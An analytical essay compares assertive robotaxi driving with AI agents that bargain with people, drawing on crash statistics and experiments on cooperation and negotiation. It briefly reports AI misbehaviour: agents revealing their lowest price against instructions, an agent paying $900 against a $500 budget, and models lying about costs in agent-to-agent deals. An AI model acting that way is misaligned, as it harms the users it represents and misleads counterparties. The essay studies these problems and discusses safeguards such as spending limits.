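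Suppose an AV travelling at 10 metres per second moves into a lane 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and then keeps a steady speed. If the driver behind starts to brake after one second, the gap has shrunk to 5 metres, and they can avoid a collision by braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. If they start after a second and a half, they need to brake twice as hard, and if they haven't braked by two seconds, they hit the AV.

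The AV's passenger saves a few seconds by not waiting for a larger gap. The other driver has to notice the AV and brake in time, and anyone following that driver may have to brake too. They all share the risk of a collision, but only the AV's passenger benefits. The other drivers also have no say in how much the AV relies on them to react.

If the driver behind hits the AV, Waymo counts the crash as front-to-rear. By June 2026, the company had recorded 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. This 48 per cent reduction is the smallest for any type of injury crash in its table. Each two-car rear-end collision involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so a fleet that never ran into the car ahead, but was hit from behind as often as human drivers are, would show a reduction of about 50 per cent.

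Waymo's totals do not separate crashes in which its cars hit another vehicle from those in which they were hit, so its cars could be getting hit about as often as human drivers are. The IIHS study found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often, but it used data from before the change and a different definition of a crash. Neither result shows that assertive merging caused the crashes, since a driver can also run into an AV that is waiting at a red light. The reduction was 44 per cent up to December 2025, so the newer figures do not indicate that these crashes became more frequent.

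Crash rates may miss some of the harm from assertive driving. For example, a driver behind the AV might brake in time to avoid it but then be hit by a third car. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own vehicle. This exclusion matches the human benchmark, because police databases don't count an untouched human-driven car as part of a crash either. But a low crash rate therefore can't rule out that an assertive AV is causing collisions between other road users.

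Cyclists face a similar problem when robotaxis stop in bike lanes to pick up or drop off passengers. A campaigner told Streetsblog NYC that Waymos do this all the time, and that the companies call it normal practice and say customers expect it. The stop is convenient for the passenger, but a cyclist may have to move into traffic or risk being hit by an opening door. One San Francisco cyclist is suing Waymo, alleging that she suffered brain and spinal injuries in a collision involving Waymos that were blocking a bike lane.

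A planner could account for these effects with a courtesy term, which penalises the AV for inconveniencing others. Outsiders would need data on hard braking and near misses, as well as crashes, to check whether this worked. Operators could collect much of that data because AVs already track the cars around them. Maxwell reports that Arizona lawmakers proposed a bill requiring companies to report near misses to regulators, but it failed to advance.

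## What does this teach about AI agents that negotiate with people?

AI agents now bargain with people over money as well as road space. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports that Walmart uses chatbots to negotiate prices and terms with suppliers, and that the online retailer ASOS has used one to haggle with customers. If such an agent misjudges the other side, it loses a deal instead of causing a crash, so lessons from driving may not carry over.

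### Do people cooperate less with an AI?

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments in which people in the United States played a short game once, against either another person or an AI agent. Participants knew which they were facing and earned two cents a point. The AI cooperated about as often as people had in the same role.

One of the games was chicken. If both players yielded, each got 70 points. If only one yielded, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither yielded, both got nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the trust game, the first player takes a risk by cooperating, and the second then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperative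 partner leaves both players worse off.

| Game | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Stag hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human (no difference was significant), but they cooperated less with the AI in return when they could gain by doing so. In the stag hunt, where players gain nothing by exploiting a partner, the difference in cooperation with AI and human partners was small enough to be chance. A wish to beat the machine therefore can't be the main reason people cooperated less with the AI.

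In a fifth game, the other player first did the participant a favour at some risk and with nothing to gain. When the other player was human, 43 per cent of participants returned the favour, compared with 22 per cent when it was an AI. Participants who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

Drivers who leave shorter gaps ahead of Waymo's cars may only be trusting the cars to brake, not exploiting them. Trust in braking can't explain how people play these games, so the games are better evidence that people exploit machines. The trust game gives the strongest result. For chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, and two-sided tests would put both p-values just above 0.05. When they repeated chicken with different descriptions of the AI, more people cooperated. The researchers attribute the increase partly to people exploiting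 the AI less and partly to greater caution during the pandemic.

The stakes in this version of chicken were also very low. A crash left a player only 40 cents worse off than yielding to someone who went, which makes the game more like haggling over a price than crossing a road. If the other player yields with probability p, going earns 100p and yielding earns 20 + 50p, so going is better whenever p is above 40 per cent. In the first section's matrix, a pedestrian had to be about 99 per cent sure that the vehicle would yield before going was the better choice.

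### The same games in Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the earlier American participants in the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, 56 per cent of second players in Japan cooperated with the AI and 66 per cent with a human, a much smaller gap than in the United States. In the prisoner's dilemma, 42 per cent of players in Japan cooperated with the AI and 41 per cent with a human.

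Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it than Americans who had, with average ratings of 2.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6. In a press release from LMU Munich, where several of the researchers work, Karpus conjectures that driverless taxis might therefore take off in Tokyo long before Berlin, London or New York.

The data don't clearly support the paper's description of exploitation as absent in Japan. Across the two games, neither of which was chicken, the odds that Japanese participants cooperated were 28 per cent lower with an AI than with a human (95 per cent confidence interval from 58 per cent lower to 22 per cent higher). The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger (p = 0.008), although most of it comes from the trust game.

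### Bargaining with a language model

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students on a business school's negotiation course bargain with GPT-5 in writing. The researchers measured each side's share of the surplus, the value a deal creates beyond what the two sides would get by walking away. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $200,000 for a building and a buyer would pay up to $300,000. At a price of $240,000, the seller gets $40,000 of the $100,000 surplus, or 40 per cent.

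In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, the students got 39.7 per cent and GPT-5 got 60.3 per cent. But the student was always the seller, and no pairs of students played the same scenario for comparison, so part of GPT-5's advantage may have come from being the buyer. In 40 negotiations over a job offer with several terms, where students took both roles, they got 53.8 per cent, which is not significantly different from half. They had just been coached in this type of negotiation.

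A tougher agent can get more from people. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which business students and professional negotiators played suppliers selling to a chatbot. When the chatbot negotiated competitively rather than collaboratively, it won larger discounts and better payment terms, and finished sooner. But the suppliers trusted it less, were less satisfied and were less keen to deal with it again. They also used more insistent and intimidating language themselves.

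Fu and colleagues compared human and AI opponents directly. At the University of Osaka, 78 people played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. Each delay multiplies the first player's points by 0.6 and the second player's by 0.4.

If both players cared only about points, the first player could claim everything in the last stage, so the second would have to offer 60 in the middle stage and keep 40. Those 40 points are worth only 16 to the second player after the delay, so the first could open by offering 16.

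Hardly anybody offered so little. Opening offers averaged 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. As first players, people earned 56.3 points a round against GPT-5.4 and 51.4 against other people, partly because fewer negotiations with the AI ended without a deal. As second players, they earned slightly less against the AI (36.7 points) than against people (38.0).

GPT-5.4 refused about one in six offers below 50. Its counteroffers gave the human 58 points on average, leaving the model with 42, worth 16.8 after the delay. In all 20 refusals in the main human–AI condition, the counteroffer would have earned the model less than the offer it had turned down.

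In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled as human also made smaller first offers to opponents labelled as AI (2.39 points) than to those labelled as human (3.33 points), and the gap did not change clearly over ten rounds. In the Osaka study, people's opening offers fell with experience, but no faster against the AI than against other people. Participants in both studies offered an AI less, but neither study found that they learned to exploit it more over time.

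### Agents bargaining with other agents

Most of the available data come from agents bargaining with each other. In one tournament described by MIT Sloan, AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations. Such results can reveal weaknesses in an agent, but they do not measure how people would respond to it.

- **Giving too much away:** In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), some models playing the seller revealed early on the lowest price they would accept, against their instructions. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that training models to be agreeable may make them concede too soon.
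- **Being aggressive:** In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), specially built statistical agents earned the most among themselves with aggressive proposals, even though other agents often refused them. Language models made more conservative proposals.
- **Following the prompt:** Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that how patient the prompt told an agent to be accounted for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the surplus.
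- **Overspending:** Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user wanted to spend $500.

### Does always conceding invite people to take more?

If a car always yields, a pedestrian's best response is to cross. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence of a similar effect outside driving. In the experiment, 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages with their partner before choosing. Participants paired with AI agents that almost always cooperated were less cooperative than those paired with other people, by about half a standard deviation.

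But they cooperated even less with selfish agents, where the gap was almost a full standard deviation. Although some people took advantage of agents that conceded, conceding still led to more cooperation than selfishness did.

People have much less to lose by testing an agent in bargaining than in traffic. If asking a shop's agent for another $10 off takes ten cents' worth of a customer's time, the request is worthwhile when its chance of success is above 1 per cent. The customer can also think before replying and try different arguments. If one works, other customers can use it on every copy of the agent, so a reputation for conceding may spread faster than it would for a human salesperson.

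When an agent makes a concession, the user it represents bears the loss, but reminding people of this may not make them more generous. In one of Fu's conditions, the AI's earnings could go to another participant. People then accepted 97.6 per cent of its offers below 50 points, up from 86.0 per cent, but did not offer it significantly more themselves. In follow-up trust games by Karpus and colleagues, people also exploited an AI that earned money for an institution.

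### When does commitment work?

A driver who commits to going first gains only if the other side notices and can still respond. The bargaining experiments support part of this. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 128 of 130 rounds, and people accepted nearly all of its low offers in the later rounds. Herold's competitive chatbot also won better terms. But neither study varied whether people noticed the agent's commitment or had time to respond, so applying that condition to negotiation is still an analogy.

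An agent that negotiates in words can easily make a commitment clear by saying that its offer is final. Getting people to believe this is harder, because an agent willing to go lower can say the same thing. The other side usually has time to compare offers or ask a manager, whereas a driver may have a second or two to brake.

Failure is also much cheaper. Suppose an agent can settle for $50 of a $100 surplus, or demand $60 and walk away if the other side refuses. The demand has the higher expected value if the chance of refusal, q, satisfies

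60(1 − q) > 50

so q must be below one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. For an AV facing a realistic crash penalty, the limit was about two in a million, so a negotiating agent can afford to misjudge people far more often.

This calculation covers only one deal. A supplier who resents the agent's demands may refuse to work with the agent's user again, and Herold's results suggest that this is a real drawback. The agent's commitment to a "final offer" is also less believable if the supplier knows that the agent can ask its user to approve a worse price.

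Taking the user out of the decision would make the commitment firmer. In Anthropic's experiment *Project Deal*, agents made deals with each other to buy and sell real goods without asking the people they represented. The iPhone purchase illustrates the danger, which is that a firm commitment makes a bad deal harder to undo.

### Could a responsive agent do better?

In the New York driving simulator, people were most at ease with the car that yielded or went depending on what they did. The closest parallel is the "fair" agent in Wang's experiment, which weighed its own interests against the joint outcome and slightly favoured its own. People cooperated with this agent about as often as with other people, and were more likely to keep agreements with it than with the cooperative or selfish agents.

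This is direct evidence for a policy between always conceding and acting selfishly. It is weaker evidence for responsiveness because participants met a new partner in every round, so the fair agent could respond to a person's messages but not to how that person had treated it before. Researchers would need to run repeated negotiations with the same people to test whether an agent avoids exploitation by answering concessions with concessions and refusing further demands.

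The fair agents sometimes broke their promises. Across all three types, people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises, but this does not show that breaking promises caused the cooperation, because the agents also differed in how they argued and how often they cooperated. A company that meets the same suppliers every year would have more to lose from a broken promise than an agent in a series of one-round games.

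A responsive agent that negotiates in words can state its conditions. For example, it can offer a 5 per cent discount if the customer pays within 30 days, so the customer knows exactly what the agent will do in return. The customer also has time to think and can suggest a different exchange. An AV has to convey its conditions by slowing down or edging forward, which people often misread.

Responding in kind can backfire, though. Herold's suppliers became more insistent when the chatbot did. If the agent had been designed to match their tone, both sides could have kept escalating until the deal collapsed. People can also pretend to be tough to win a concession. The user bears the loss in both cases, so the agent needs a lowest acceptable price that does not depend on how hard the other side pushes.

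### What if the agent's model of the person is wrong?

Confidence-aware monitors make an AV more cautious when a driver stops behaving as the AV's model predicts. Negotiating agents need something similar, because tactics that work on other agents may fail with people. In a negotiation between two agents in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), the buyer offered $350 and the seller countered with $375. The buyer then lowered its offer and still got a deal. According to the paper, such a move would likely stall with a human seller.

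Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) write in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence is mixed on whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI as they do from a person. They propose running large experiments between agents and correcting the results with smaller samples of human negotiations. This would check a model before deployment, but it would not detect when a particular customer doesn't fit the model.

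An agent could make that check during the negotiation. Suppose its model gives a 90 per cent chance that the seller will accept each of its next three offers, and the seller refuses them all. If the predictions are independent, the model put the chance of this result at one in a thousand. The agent should then stop relying on the model and either ask what the seller wants or return the decision to its user. None of the bargaining experiments with people tested such a monitor, so the support for it comes only from an analogy with driving.

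A negotiating agent has more time to notice that a person has stopped cooperating than an AV, which may have only half a second to notice this in a driver. The agent can also use what the person says, but the person may be bluffing. In negotiations between agents, Zhu and colleagues found that models often lied more when only the price was at stake, because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check. A person can make the same claims, and an agent that believes them may wrongly conclude that its model of the person fits well. If the person has a reputation from earlier deals, the agent can compare their claims with how those deals turned out.

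When an agent negotiates over money, the user can also set a simpler safeguard, a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed however it models the seller. A $500 limit would have blocked the $900 iPhone purchase, but it would not stop the agent from paying $500 for a phone that the seller would have sold for $400.
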